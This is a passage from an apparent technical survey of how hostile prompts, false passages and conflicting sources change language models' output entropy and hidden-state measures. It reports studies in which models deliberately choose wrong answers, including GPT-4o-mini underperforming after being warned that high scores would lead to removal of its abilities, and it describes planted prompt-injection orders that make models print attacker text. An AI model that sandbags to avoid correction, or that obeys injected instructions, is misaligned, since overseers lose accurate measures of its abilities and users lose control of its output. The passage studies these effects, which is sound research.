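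Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the pilot study's instruction to underperform, but they did follow an instruction to pick the least likely answer. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, this second instruction cut Qwen's accuracy to between 2.4% and 12.0%, depending on the subject, and Phi's to between 3.0% and 8.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. A model can only score far below chance if its answers depend on which option is correct, so these models were often avoiding the right answer rather than defaulting to a favourite letter. Llama-3-8B never scored below 10% under any of the pilot's instructions.

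A threatening tone alone had little effect on accuracy. One prompt in the pilot contained a warning about a high-stakes test under adversarial conditions but no instruction to fail. With this prompt, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the honest baseline for all three models in every subject.

Larger models that reason in text can also avoid correct answers deliberately. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) had one model write documents warning another that a high score would lead to the removal of its abilities. With the most effective documents, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on multiple-choice arithmetic fell from 97.8% to 4.0%, and its written reasoning usually worked out the right answer before choosing a different one. Chaudhary did not measure the spread of letters, so the model might still have favoured one wrong letter over others, though it was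 clearly using the questions.

Research on ordinary prompts also suggests that large models might not collapse as Llama-3-8B did. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how accuracy changed when the correct answer always appeared at the same letter. The changes were large in Qwen3-1.7B and much smaller in Qwen3-32B, and adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced them in almost every model. An 8-billion-parameter model that has to answer immediately is therefore close to a worst case for letter preferences. This is only indirect evidence about hostile prompts, because the models were asked to answer correctly.

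### Pressure on frontier models

In *The Compliance Trap*, Kumar (2026) found that hostile prompts made 8 of 11 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, less accurate on 291 tasks that require metacognition, which here means recognising the limits of one's knowledge or noticing a mistake. The tasks tested whether models would decline unanswerable questions, ask for clarification of ambiguous requests, and find errors in draft solutions.

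The hostile prompt combined a system message that threatened the model, for example with shutdown or replacement, and a line after the task that ruled out the cautious response. For unanswerable questions, this line told the model to choose a letter and not refuse. For the other tasks, it told the model either not to ask for clarification or not to claim that the solution contained errors. Accuracy fell by 12 to 30 percentage points in eight models but barely changed in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 2 2B, a very small Google model.

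Kumar then separated the two parts, using six conditions in all:

| System message | Order not to refuse, ask or object | Extra material | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | None | Baseline |
| None | No | Neutral request to reason in a scratchpad | Control for added text |
| Threat | No | Scratchpad request adapted from Anthropic's | Effect of the threat |
| Threat | No | Neutral scratchpad request | Effect of the scratchpad's wording |
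| Threat | Yes | None | Full pressure |
| Harmless | Yes | None | Effect of the order |

The threat without the order changed accuracy by less than three percentage points in every model, relative to the control for added text. The order with a harmless system message reduced accuracy in the same eight models that did worse under full pressure. The threat increased the loss in most of these models, but seemed to reduce it in Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 27 points with the harmless message to 16 under full pressure.

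These results show that the order mattered more than the threat, but "collapse" may be a misleading name for them. Each version of the order forbids the response that the scoring counts as correct, so a model that obeys will fail even if its judgement is intact. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results fit this interpretation. Under full pressure, its accuracy hardly changed on answerable questions but fell from 100% to 15.7% on unanswerable ones.

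This loss of accuracy would also have made DeepSeek's answers more varied. At baseline, it declined every unanswerable question, so the entropy of its answers was zero if refusal counts as one possible answer. Under pressure, it declined 15.7% and gave a letter for the other 84.3%. Kumar did not report the entropy, but it would be between 0.43 nats, if DeepSeek always chose the same letter, and 1.60 nats, if it chose all four equally often. The experiment therefore provides no evidence of behavioural entropy collapse, and suggests that entropy rose on these questions.

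Kumar attributes the Claude models' resistance to Anthropic's training method, but comparing models from different developers cannot isolate the effect of that method, because the models differ in many other ways. The resistance was also incomplete. Accuracy on requests that needed clarification fell by 14 points in Haiku and 20 in Sonnet.

### Injected instructions that dictate the text

An instruction can also narrow outputs by specifying exactly what to write. In *DualSentinel*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B prompts containing planted orders to print a particular sentence, phrase or web address. Token entropy, calculated over the 20 most likely tokens at each position, was mostly below 0.01 while the models wrote the attacker's text, and it barely changed from one token to the next. In ordinary replies, entropy rose and fell, and approached zero only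 briefly.

A model that obeys such an order on every question also loses variety across questions. This may be due much more to copying than to hostility, because copying a given sentence leaves almost no choice about the next token. A harmless request to repeat a sentence would probably have a similar effect. Pang and colleagues also found occasional flat, low-entropy stretches in ordinary replies, typically where the model was writing an idiom or a common phrase.

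### An informal experiment with contradictory instructions

One blog experiment seems to show that contradictory instructions can preserve variety. Strix Research's *The Anti-Identity Paradox* (2026) describes tests of Qwen3-8B, a small model whose written reasoning users can switch on or off. The author, Strix, is an AI agent built by the programmer Tim Kellogg. Strix had the model generate text for 30 rounds without user input, under one of three system prompts. According to Strix Research's *Collapse Dynamics* (2026), text counted as collapsed when at least three consecutive messages had a similarity above 0.9.

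| System prompt | Collapse rate, reasoning on | Collapse rate, reasoning off | Vendi score, reasoning on | Vendi score, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67% | 2.08 | 1.99 |
| Clear values ("be honest, be reliable") | 67% | 67% | 1.37 | 1.90 |
| Contradictory ("be fast AND thorough") | 0% | 100% | 1.93 | 1.60 |

Strix Research's data are more consistent with reasoning preventing repetition than with contradictions preventing it. Strix Research itself concludes that contradictions stop a model from settling into a loop by keeping it reasoning about which instruction applies. With reasoning on, the contradictory prompt did better than the clear one, but using no system prompt gave the same collapse rate as the contradictory prompt and a slightly higher Vendi score. With reasoning off, the contradictory prompt had the worst results on both measures.

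The post also lists only three runs for the contradictory prompt with reasoning on and three for the clear one, so 0% and 67% mean none out of three and two out of three. If the prompts made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur 40% of the time. The runs varied in length from about 4,000 tokens to almost 300,000, which makes their Vendi scores hard to compare.

In a later post, Strix Research's *I Ran 63 Experiments on Myself*, the agent withdrew three of its earlier assumptions about collapse, but not the claim about contradictory instructions. That claim still needs a larger experiment. "Be fast and thorough" is also a mild conflict, because a model can compromise between the two. The result may not apply to instructions that cannot be satisfied together, or to prompts written to make a model fail.

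## Does false or conflicting information narrow the output or spread it?

False statements and conflicting sources sometimes narrow a model's answers and sometimes spread them out. Entropy depends on how the model divides probability among the possible answers, not on which answer is true. A false statement lowers entropy if it moves nearly all the probability onto one wrong answer, and raises it if it only makes the model less certain of the right one.

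Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one a probability of 80%. The table shows some ways added context could change that probability.

| Added context | Right answer | Wrong answer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Two evenly matched claims | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| A false claim with a moderate effect | 20% | 80% | 0.50 |
| A false claim with a strong effect | 5% | 95% | 0.20 |

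Entropy is highest when probability is split evenly between the answers, so a false claim can raise it, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on how persuasive the claim is and how confident the model was without it. If a model gave the right answer a probability of 99% without any context, its entropy would be only 0.06 nats, and a false claim could lower that only by raising the wrong answer's probability above 99%.

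If this explanation is correct, one coherent false passage should narrow the answers of a model that was unsure, and two opposing passages should spread them. Experiments only partly support each prediction.

### One false passage

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, report that misleading passages can turn correct answers into confident wrong ones. They tested Fanar1-9b, a model built mainly for Arabic, along with Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They sampled 15 answers to each factual question under each of three conditions: no context, a correct passage, or a misleading passage written by another AI model. They called a question mostly right if more than 60% of the answers were correct, and mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were.

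With misleading passages, the share of correct answers clustered near zero. Zhou and colleagues found that estimated uncertainty tended to fall on questions that went from mostly right to mostly wrong, strongly in Gemma but only modestly in Fanar. In one example, Qwen answered "Joe Biden" when asked who the US president was. When given a passage in which "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it answered "Oliver Trump" and gave its chosen tokens higher scores than before.

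However, the uncertainty estimate was not Shannon entropy. It treats the model's raw scores as amounts of evidence:

$$EU = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)}$$

Here $a_k$ is the $k$-th highest score for the next token, and $K$ is the number of scores included. In the earlier example of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the estimate is 3/6, or 0.50. If every score rises by 10, the estimate drops to 3/36, or 0.08, but the probabilities and the token entropy do not change. A lower estimate therefore doesn't necessarily mean lower entropy.

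Two other choices made the models more likely to appear confident. Zhou and colleagues averaged only the least uncertain tokens in each reply, and they compared only questions on which the misleading passage had clearly led the model to answer wrongly, which would have excluded a question with half its answers right. The repeated samples are better evidence of narrowing, since the models often gave wrong answers almost every time, though those wrong answers could have differed from one another.

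In a multiple-choice test, wrong answers converged on a single option. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on questions that each had answered correctly without context. When the prompt included a true passage that did not apply to the question, the models chose the wrong option it suggested in 29.3% of cases, chose a different wrong option in 1.7%, and declined to answer in 12.2%. When the passage was false but did apply to the question, they chose the suggested option in 75.4% of cases.

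Part of this pull may come from contextual entrainment, a tendency to favour tokens already in the prompt. The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. OLMo-2-13B chose the suggested option 72.8% of the time even when the passage was true but irrelevant, while the other five did so 16% to 26% of the time. As with other false cues, the answers can still vary from one question to the next.

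In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured token entropy directly and found a much smaller effect. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten Wikipedia passages for each of 5,008 questions, one passage at a time. Average entropy at the answer's first token was 1.22 nats with passages that two judge models both labelled misleading, and 1.33 nats with the others.

Some of those other passages had no useful answer, which would leave the model guessing. The difference may therefore show only that a passage with a clear answer narrows the output, whether or not the answer is true. This would fit their finding that entropy did not reliably separate misleading passages from supporting ones for the same question. A system that always kept the answer with the lowest entropy relied on a misleading passage 30.3% of the time, hardly more than the 28.9% expected from a random choice.

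Hsu and colleagues partly reversed the effect by adding a short fixed text between the passage and the question. They used reinforcement learning to find wording that raised entropy after misleading passages but not after supporting ones. In one example, entropy rose from 0.0013 to 0.0121 nats after the misleading passage and from 0.0021 to 0.0039 after the supporting one. With this text, the same selection rule relied on misleading passages 26.0% of the time. The effect of a false passage on entropy depends partly on the rest of the prompt.

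### Wrong captions and wrong reasoning

False text raised entropy in an experiment on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five reasoning models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. Some prompts contained a caption that pointed to a wrong answer, and others required the model to continue from incorrect reasoning.

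Zhao and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the option letters at the first generated token to add up to 1, as Vera recommends. Both kinds of false text raised the average entropy of the answer letter and lowered the probability of the correct letter. The models often moved towards an even split instead of settling on the wrong answer.

The averages combine two patterns. SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial kept a fairly high probability on the correct letter, and false text mainly made them less certain. In VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, wrong reasoning pushed the probability of the correct letter close to zero but changed entropy only moderately. Zhao and colleagues describe these two models as closer to "confidently misled" than to uncertain.

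The models' initial certainty may explain why entropy did not fall even in the most misled models. Zhao and colleagues also measured entropy over the whole vocabulary at the answer. With ordinary prompts, it was below 0.001 for Vision-R1 and below 0.04 for VLAA-Thinker on all four tests they list, so false text could hardly have lowered it. This measure differs from the entropy of the answer letter, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

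When Zhao and colleagues added a brief expression of doubt, either "but I could be wrong" in the caption or "but I think" in the reasoning, the probability of the correct letter rose substantially, often to near its normal level. Entropy generally remained above normal. An almost empty piece of reasoning raised entropy more than any false text did, yet it left the probability of the correct letter nearly unchanged. Higher entropy alone therefore does not show that false information has misled a model.

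The models also rarely expressed this uncertainty in their answers. Zhao and colleagues added "I'm not sure" as an answer option and told the models to choose it when unsure. With a wrong caption, the five models chose it between 0.3% and 9.9% of the time on average, and all five were slightly less accurate than without the option.

Models' stated confidence also suggests that the starting point matters. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o to answer questions and state their confidence. The table compares prompts with no evidence and prompts in which every sentence of evidence was false.

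| Model and questions | Confidence, no evidence | Confidence, false evidence | Accuracy, no evidence | Accuracy, false evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, maths | 74% | 93% | 8% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, science | 85% | 83% | 67% | 57% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 92% | 88% | 24% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, science | 93% | 88% | 73% | 68% |

Kim and colleagues tested how false evidence affects the confidence that models state. Confidence rose only for GPT-3.5-turbo on maths, where it had started lowest. In the other three cases, it started higher and dropped a little. Only the drop in GPT-4o was statistically significant. The pattern matches the worked example, but stated confidence is not entropy, and a single large rise is weak evidence.

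The explanation must also cover orders to answer wrongly, which do not name a particular answer. *Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who intercepts and alters a user's question before it reaches the model. One attack adds an order to give only a wrong answer, and another adds a false fact. The order to answer wrongly was the most effective attack, succeeding up to 85.3% of the time, and the resulting wrong answers had high uncertainty.

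The explanation predicts this. A false statement that Marie Curie won a certain Nobel Prize points to one name, but an instruction to answer wrongly rules out only the right one. When the question has lettered options, the model's strong preference for one letter could cancel this effect, as may have happened in Cacioli's experiments.

### Does more false material have a larger effect?

One false document can do nearly as much damage as five. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested six systems that search for documents and write up conclusions, each combining a language model with research software. No system reached the false conclusion without a planted document.

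| Planted false documents | Share of false conclusions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 59.5% |
| 3 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 60.3% |
| 5 | 58.3% |

These rates do not show how much the answers to any one task varied. A rate of 55% could mean that a model reached a false conclusion about half the time on every task, or that it did so every time on just over half the tasks and never on the rest. Entropy within a task would be close to its maximum in the first case and zero in the second.

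True evidence can offset false evidence, especially if it agrees with what the model learned in training. Kim and colleagues combined true evidence with half as many false sentences. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 90.5% with this mixture and 91.5% with the true evidence alone. Its stated confidence was 97.7% with the mixture and 98.6% with the true evidence alone.

A much larger majority of correct information protected models less in tasks they could not solve from memory. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, asked four small models to infer a rule from examples. The rule was an arithmetic operation in one task and the meaning of invented words in the other. Changing one example to follow a different rule lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58. Accuracy fell even when seven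 of the eight examples were correct.

When the false example turned a right answer into a wrong one on the arithmetic task, Qwen3-4B's wrong answer followed the false rule 81% of the time. Jiao and colleagues also asked the model to state the rule, and decoded the probabilities of the true and false rules from the hidden states at each layer. In the last layer they list, the false example lowered the probability of the true rule from 53% to 39% and raised that of the false rule from zero to 22%. They link this effect to particular attention heads.

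The false example therefore divided the probability between two rules, as the worked example suggests it should. But Qwen3-4B's average entropy rose only slightly, from 0.095 to 0.116 nats. This suggests that most of its answers remained nearly certain and the split occurred mainly in a minority of cases.

### Does it matter which claim comes first?

Models tend to rely more on information near the start of the context, so two claims with equal support may not have equal influence. In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) gave six models 20 sentences about each of 20 topics and asked for a summary of the topic. They made sentences false by swapping the names of people and places. They then measured the share of statements in each reply that the context supported, whether or not those statements were true.

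| Sentences in the context | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 90B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true | 72.1% | 76.3% | 67.1% |
| True half first | 71.2% | 74.4% | 67.4% |
| False half first | 68.5% | 64.4% | 63.1% |
| All false | 69.4% | 66.9% | 61.5% |

All six models relied on the context more when the true half came first. The difference was 10 points in Llama 3.2 90B but under 3 points in GPT-4o. With only 20 topics, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Even when every sentence was false, most models still took more than half of their statements from the context. Tao and colleagues did not measure entropy, and repeated replies can all follow the context closely whether they are identical or varied.

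### Two documents that disagree

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested one-sided and balanced evidence in the same experiment. It used 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. Six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered with no page, with each page alone, and with both pages in each order. Han and colleagues calculated entropy from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", rescaled to sum to 1, so the maximum was 0.69 nats.

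The table gives average accuracy and the difference in entropy from the prompt with only the correct document. The figure for the wrong document alone comes from subtracting the published differences.

| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy | Difference in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 91.6% | 0 |
| Wrong only | 42.5% | +0.100 |
| Both, correct first | 82.5% | +0.085 |
| Both, wrong first | 71.4% | +0.110 |

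Adding the wrong document to the correct one raised entropy in all six models, whichever came first, which agrees with the worked example. However, the prompts with both documents had almost the same average entropy as the prompt with only the wrong document. Adding the correct document in front of the wrong one lowered entropy in four models, raised it in one and left it unchanged in another. Giving the models both documents therefore did not consistently spread the output more than giving them only the wrong one.

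The most likely reason is that a false document creates a conflict even when it is the only document in the prompt. The models answered 82.4% of the questions correctly with no document, so a false one usually contradicted something they had learned. Suppose a false document leaves a model with a 30% probability for the right answer and 70% for the wrong one, an entropy of 0.61 nats. Adding the correct document might raise the right answer to 75%, which lowers the entropy to 0.56 nats. The model becomes slightly more certain even though the two documents contradict each other.

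The order of the documents also almost completely determined some answers. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B gave "yes" a probability of nearly 100% if the correct document came first, and gave "no" nearly 100% if the wrong document came first. Across the six models, reversing the order changed 11.4% to 25.2% of the answers.

In the cholesterol example, entropy is almost zero for either order, but it reaches the maximum of 0.69 nats when the answers from both orders are pooled. A researcher who tried only one order would conclude that the conflict had not spread the output. Experiments on conflicting sources therefore need to test both orders and report entropy within each order and across both.

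These results support the idea that entropy depends on the balance between competing answers. They do not support the simpler rule that one false claim narrows the output and two opposing claims spread it, because a model's prior knowledge and the order of the claims can both shift the balance. Han and colleagues did not test two documents that agreed with each other, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the disagreement and how much from the extra text.

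### Conflicts between values

Some prompts contain conflicting values, so there may be no single correct answer. Ryan SangBaek Kim studied such prompts in *The affective thermodynamic relationship* (Communications AI & Computing, 2026) and described the work in *The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not* (Springer Nature Communities). The study used 60 scenarios with five levels of conflict. One example is a choice between protecting someone's privacy and disclosing information that might prevent harm. Three families of language models produced more than 9,000 responses.

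Ryan Kim studied when models undergo "interpretative collapse", meaning that they stop engaging with both sides of a dilemma. A collapsed response might swing between incompatible positions, fall back on generic safety language or offer reassurance without addressing the conflict. The estimated probability of collapse rose steadily with entropy per token.

The label describes the quality of a single response, not the variety of a set of responses, so it does not measure behavioural entropy collapse. Here it applied more often when entropy was higher. A low-entropy response could still ignore one side of the dilemma, and a varied set of responses could all discuss both sides well.

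Temperature may explain part of the relationship. Ryan Kim used five temperatures, and a higher temperature both raises entropy and makes incoherent text more likely, so entropy and incoherence could rise together even if the conflict had no effect. Some scenarios might also produce both high entropy and poor responses for other reasons. Ryan Kim acknowledges that the results would need a new interpretation if the pattern disappeared in an analysis that accounted for differences between scenarios.

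The human ratings are a more serious problem. Three trained raters judged 1,500 responses, and pairs of raters agreed about 57% of the time. Their kappa scores, which measure agreement beyond chance, were only 0.04 to 0.05, so chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement. The fitted curves explained more than 90% of the variation in estimated collapse rates, but a close fit cannot show that the raters were measuring the same thing.

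## How is internal structure measured, and why can it differ from outputs?

Researchers reduce a model's hidden states and attention weights to simpler summaries, and each kind of summary answers a different question.

| Measure | What it uses | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine drift | Two hidden states | How different are their directions? |
| Participation ratio | A set of hidden states | Over how many directions does the set spread? |
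| Matrix-based entropy | A set of hidden states | How evenly does the set spread over those directions? |
| Correlation dimension | A set or sequence of points | How fast does the number of close pairs grow with distance? |
| Persistent homology | A set of hidden states | At what distances do clusters merge and loops form? |
| Attention entropy | Attention weights | How widely does the model spread its attention over the text? |
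| Probe | Hidden states with known labels | Can a simple classifier read a given property from them? |

### A state, a path and a cloud

The meaning of a measure depends on which hidden states it uses. A researcher might study a single state, such as that of the prompt's last token at layer 20. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) uses the path of states at one layer during one generation, with one state for each new token. A third option is a cloud of states, one from each of many prompts.

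Researchers do not use these terms consistently. In *Representations in Motion* (2026), a "trajectory" runs from layer to layer, not from token to token. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) combines up to 30 generated tokens from each of 50 maths questions and estimates the dimension of the combined set. A low estimate could mean that each answer follows a simple path, or that the paths for different questions lie close together.

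The cloud can narrow without the model sampling from a narrower range of answers to any one prompt. If 1,000 prompts all lead to the same last-layer state, and that state gives ten letters equal probability, the cloud has no width but token entropy is 2.30 nats for every prompt. If the 1,000 states instead lie far apart and each gives one letter nearly all the probability, the cloud is wide but token entropy is close to zero.

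If every prompt leads to the same last-layer state, the next token cannot depend on the prompt, so the mutual information between prompt and next token is zero. Mutual information can also be low when the states are widely spread, because they may differ in ways that hardly affect the next token.

Most of a cloud's width may be of this kind. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, grouped late-layer states from Wikipedia text by the token that came next. In 13 of 14 models, 79% to 91% of the variance was within these groups, and differences between the groups' averages made up the rest. So a prompt could, in principle, remove most of a cloud's width and leave the distinctions between next tokens intact.

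### Cosine drift

Cosine drift measures how far apart two hidden states, $a$ and $b$, are in direction:

$$\text{drift} = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Drift is 0 for states that point the same way, 1 for states at right angles and 2 for opposite states. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, so their drift is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. The drift between (3, 4) and (6, 8) is 0, although the second is twice as long.

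*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) used this measure to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. Drift was 0.013 at the first layer and 0.51 at layer 28. To study prompts instead, a researcher would keep the weights fixed and compare the states that a hostile prompt and its control produce at the same layer.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of hidden-state vectors, which can discard useful information. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) used the movement of hidden states across tokens and layers to predict whether answers were correct. In the Qwen3 reasoning models, cosine similarity predicted correctness much worse than ordinary distance did, and one version of the cosine measure often did worse than chance. In Llama-3.1-8B and a maths model without the same reasoning training, cosine similarity sometimes did as well as ordinary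 distance or better.

Comparisons between layers are also risky, because the direction that represents a property can change with depth. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), most steering directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the direction for the same property two layers away. Eight layers away, the similarity was close to that between random directions. A difference between a state at layer 10 and one at layer 18 could therefore reflect depth rather than the prompt.

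Researchers often subtract the average from a set of vectors before comparing them by cosine similarity. Abrahao proves that if the $K$ resulting vectors have equal lengths, the average cosine between pairs is $-1/(K-1)$, whatever the model has learned. For ten vectors, this is about −0.11.

Distances and angles also depend on coordinates that the outputs do not determine. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, points out that one could transform a layer's coordinates and adjust the later computation to compensate, which would change the distances between hidden states without changing the outputs. Picozzi ranked pairs of contexts by distance in ten models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for distances between next-token probabilities and 0.62 for distances between middle-layer states. Comparing two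 prompts within one model avoids part of this problem because the coordinates stay the same. But a drift of 0.3 in Llama is not necessarily as large a change as a drift of 0.3 in Qwen.

### How many directions a set of states uses

The participation ratio estimates the number of directions over which a set of states spreads. The researcher finds the set's principal directions, calculates the variance $\lambda_i$ along each one, and combines the variances:

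$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If four directions each have a variance of 4, the ratio is $16^2/64 = 4$. If the variances are 13, 1, 1 and 1, the total is still 16, but the ratio is $16^2/172$, or about 1.5, because most of the variance is along one direction.

The participation ratio does not depend on the cloud's overall spread. Four variances of 0.04 also give a ratio of 4, so a cloud's variance could fall to a hundredth of its original value without changing the ratio. Researchers who want to know whether a cloud has shrunk should therefore also report its total variance.

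*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applies the same formula to models' outputs and finds that all five alternative phrasings of a prompt gave a higher ratio than the original. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) instead applies it to last-layer states pooled from 100 prompts, and calculates token entropy for the same models. The two numbers describe different things because token entropy measures uncertainty after one piece of text, while the ratio includes differences between prompts.

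Matrix-based entropy starts from similar variances but treats each one's share of the total, $\lambda_i/\sum_j \lambda_j$, as a probability. Its most common version is the Shannon entropy of these shares. Four equal variances give an entropy of 1.39 nats, or four effective directions. Variances of 13, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.69 nats, or 2.0 effective directions, compared with a participation ratio of 1.5. The participation ratio is lower because squaring the variances gives more weight to the largest. The Vendi score applies the same entropy formula to similarities between outputs.

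### Repetition and prompt entropy in Pythia

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, used matrix-based entropy to study how repetition affects the hidden states of Pythia 410M, a small open model. They calculated this "prompt entropy" from the states of all the tokens in a single prompt. It therefore doesn't measure how states vary across prompts or how they change as the model generates a reply.

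In each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, researchers replaced a growing share of the tokens with one token from the same passage. In one example, a sentence about gold dollars gradually filled with the word "Mint". Prompt entropy in the middle layers fell as repetition increased. Replacing tokens with random ones raised it, especially in the early layers.

Some of the fall follows almost automatically from the repetition in the prompt. Pythia gives every copy of a token the same initial vector, so a repetitive prompt has less variety even before the first layer. Skean and colleagues interpret the fall in the middle layers as compression of redundant information, but it could partly be carried over from the repetition in the input.

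The experiment on internal representations did not measure output entropy. Tanner found that repeated filler lowered the entropy of Claude's openings on one question, but did not measure internal representations. The two experiments also used different models and different kinds of repetition, so their results do not establish a link between internal compression and less varied output. A model could detect the repetition in a prompt, compress it internally and still give varied replies.

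Low internal entropy is not necessarily a fault. Skean and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B tended to be more accurate on exam subjects with lower middle-layer entropy (correlation −0.43). An average can also combine different groups of prompts. On medical questions, the distribution of prompt entropy in the middle layers of some models had two peaks. Differences in length, difficulty or overlap with the training data did not explain them.

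### Dimension, clusters and loops

Correlation dimension describes how the number of close pairs grows with distance. If $S(\varepsilon)$ is the share of pairs less than $\varepsilon$ apart, the dimension is the exponent $d$ in

$$S(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^d$$

for small distances. On a line, doubling the distance doubles the share of close pairs, so $d$ is 1. On a flat surface it multiplies the share by four, so $d$ is 2. If doubling the distance raised the share from 1% to 8%, $d$ would be 3.

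In *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025) calculated this dimension as models read a text. It was about 6.5 for encyclopedia articles and 5 for computer code, but usually above 10 for shuffled words. A random process that increasingly repeats its earlier choices scored below 2. They used the logarithms of the next-token probabilities as points, not hidden states, so they measured the models' outputs.

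*Chaos in reason* (2026) applies the same idea to paths of hidden states. In a model with 1,536 numbers per state, the first layer's path resembled random vectors, while the last layer's had a far lower dimension. The paper treats this result as a sign of structure, not a precise estimate, partly because the measured dimension depends on the choice of distance measure.

Persistent homology tracks how a set of points joins up as a distance threshold grows. For example, the four corners of a square with sides of length 1 are separate components below a threshold of 1. At 1, the sides connect them into one component with a loop around an empty middle. At about 1.41, the diagonals connect as well, and triangles fill the loop. The method records the distances at which each component or loop appears and disappears. Features that last over a wide range of distances are less likely to be noise.

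In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) represented each prompt as a point, given by the model's internal state at the prompt's last token. They drew samples of 4,096 points and summarized the connected components and loops in each sample with 41 numbers. These numbers differed between ordinary prompts and prompts with injected instructions. They describe how the states of different prompts are arranged, so they do not measure how varied the replies to any one prompt are.

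Unlike the participation ratio, most of these numbers depend on scale. If the square's sides were 2, the loop would appear at 2 and disappear at 2.83. The ratio of the two distances would stay the same, so researchers can use it to separate a change of shape from a change of size.

### Attention entropy

Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to a hidden state. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights. A head's weights add up to 1, so we can compute their Shannon entropy, which is called attention entropy. It is zero if all the weight goes to one token.

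Attention entropy depends on whether it is calculated before or after averaging over heads. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) calculates entropy for each head and then averages over heads and layers. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) averages the heads' weights first and then calculates entropy. Suppose one head attends only to a one-token question and another attends only to a one-token injected instruction. The first method gives 0 because each head puts all its weight on one token, while the second gives 0.69 nats because the averaged weights are split evenly between the two tokens.

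Attention entropy also depends on prompt length. Its maximum is 4.61 nats for 100 tokens and 6.91 for 1,000, so a long hostile prompt can raise it simply by adding text. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) warns that low attention entropy does not show which content receives the attention. An attention head could move all its weight from the question to the injected instruction without changing its entropy.

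Output entropy can rise sharply when attention entropy does not. In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, output entropy had extreme spikes at some tokens, while attention entropy was more stable in all four models.

### Probes

A probe tests whether a particular property can be read from hidden states. A researcher trains one by fitting a simple classifier to states with known labels, such as the correct answer to each question, and then tests it on new examples. A probe may still work after a cloud of states has changed shape, because the property may depend on only a few directions.

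A probe may pick up information that is obvious from the prompt's wording, so good accuracy alone does not show that the model computed anything useful. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) controls for this when using hidden states to predict how sensitive Qwen2.5-7B's answers to physics problems are to misleading cues. The best layer scored 0.760, compared with 0.651 for a classifier given only the prompt's words.

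How much hidden states improve a prediction over the prompt text alone depends on the property being predicted. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for whether the model would answer correctly was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used the prompt alone, a difference within the noise. A probe for whether the model would refuse or make something up beat a word-based classifier by 7.4 points. Research on hostile prompts needs comparisons like these because a probe could easily tell a hostile prompt from a polite one by its vocabulary.

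When a probe fails, the information may be gone, or it may have moved to a direction the probe does not use. Researchers should therefore first apply a probe trained on honest prompts to hostile ones, then train a new probe on the hostile prompts.

Success does not show that the model uses the information either. As described earlier, steering along a model's internal representation of its own entropy barely changed its output entropy.

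### Why outputs and hidden states can change separately

The last step from hidden state to output explains why dissociation is possible. Picozzi writes the next-token probabilities as

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(W h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the last hidden state, the matrix $W$ and the list $b$ are fixed after training, and softmax is the earlier formula that turns scores (logits) into probabilities. Many models have no $b$, so the examples below omit it.

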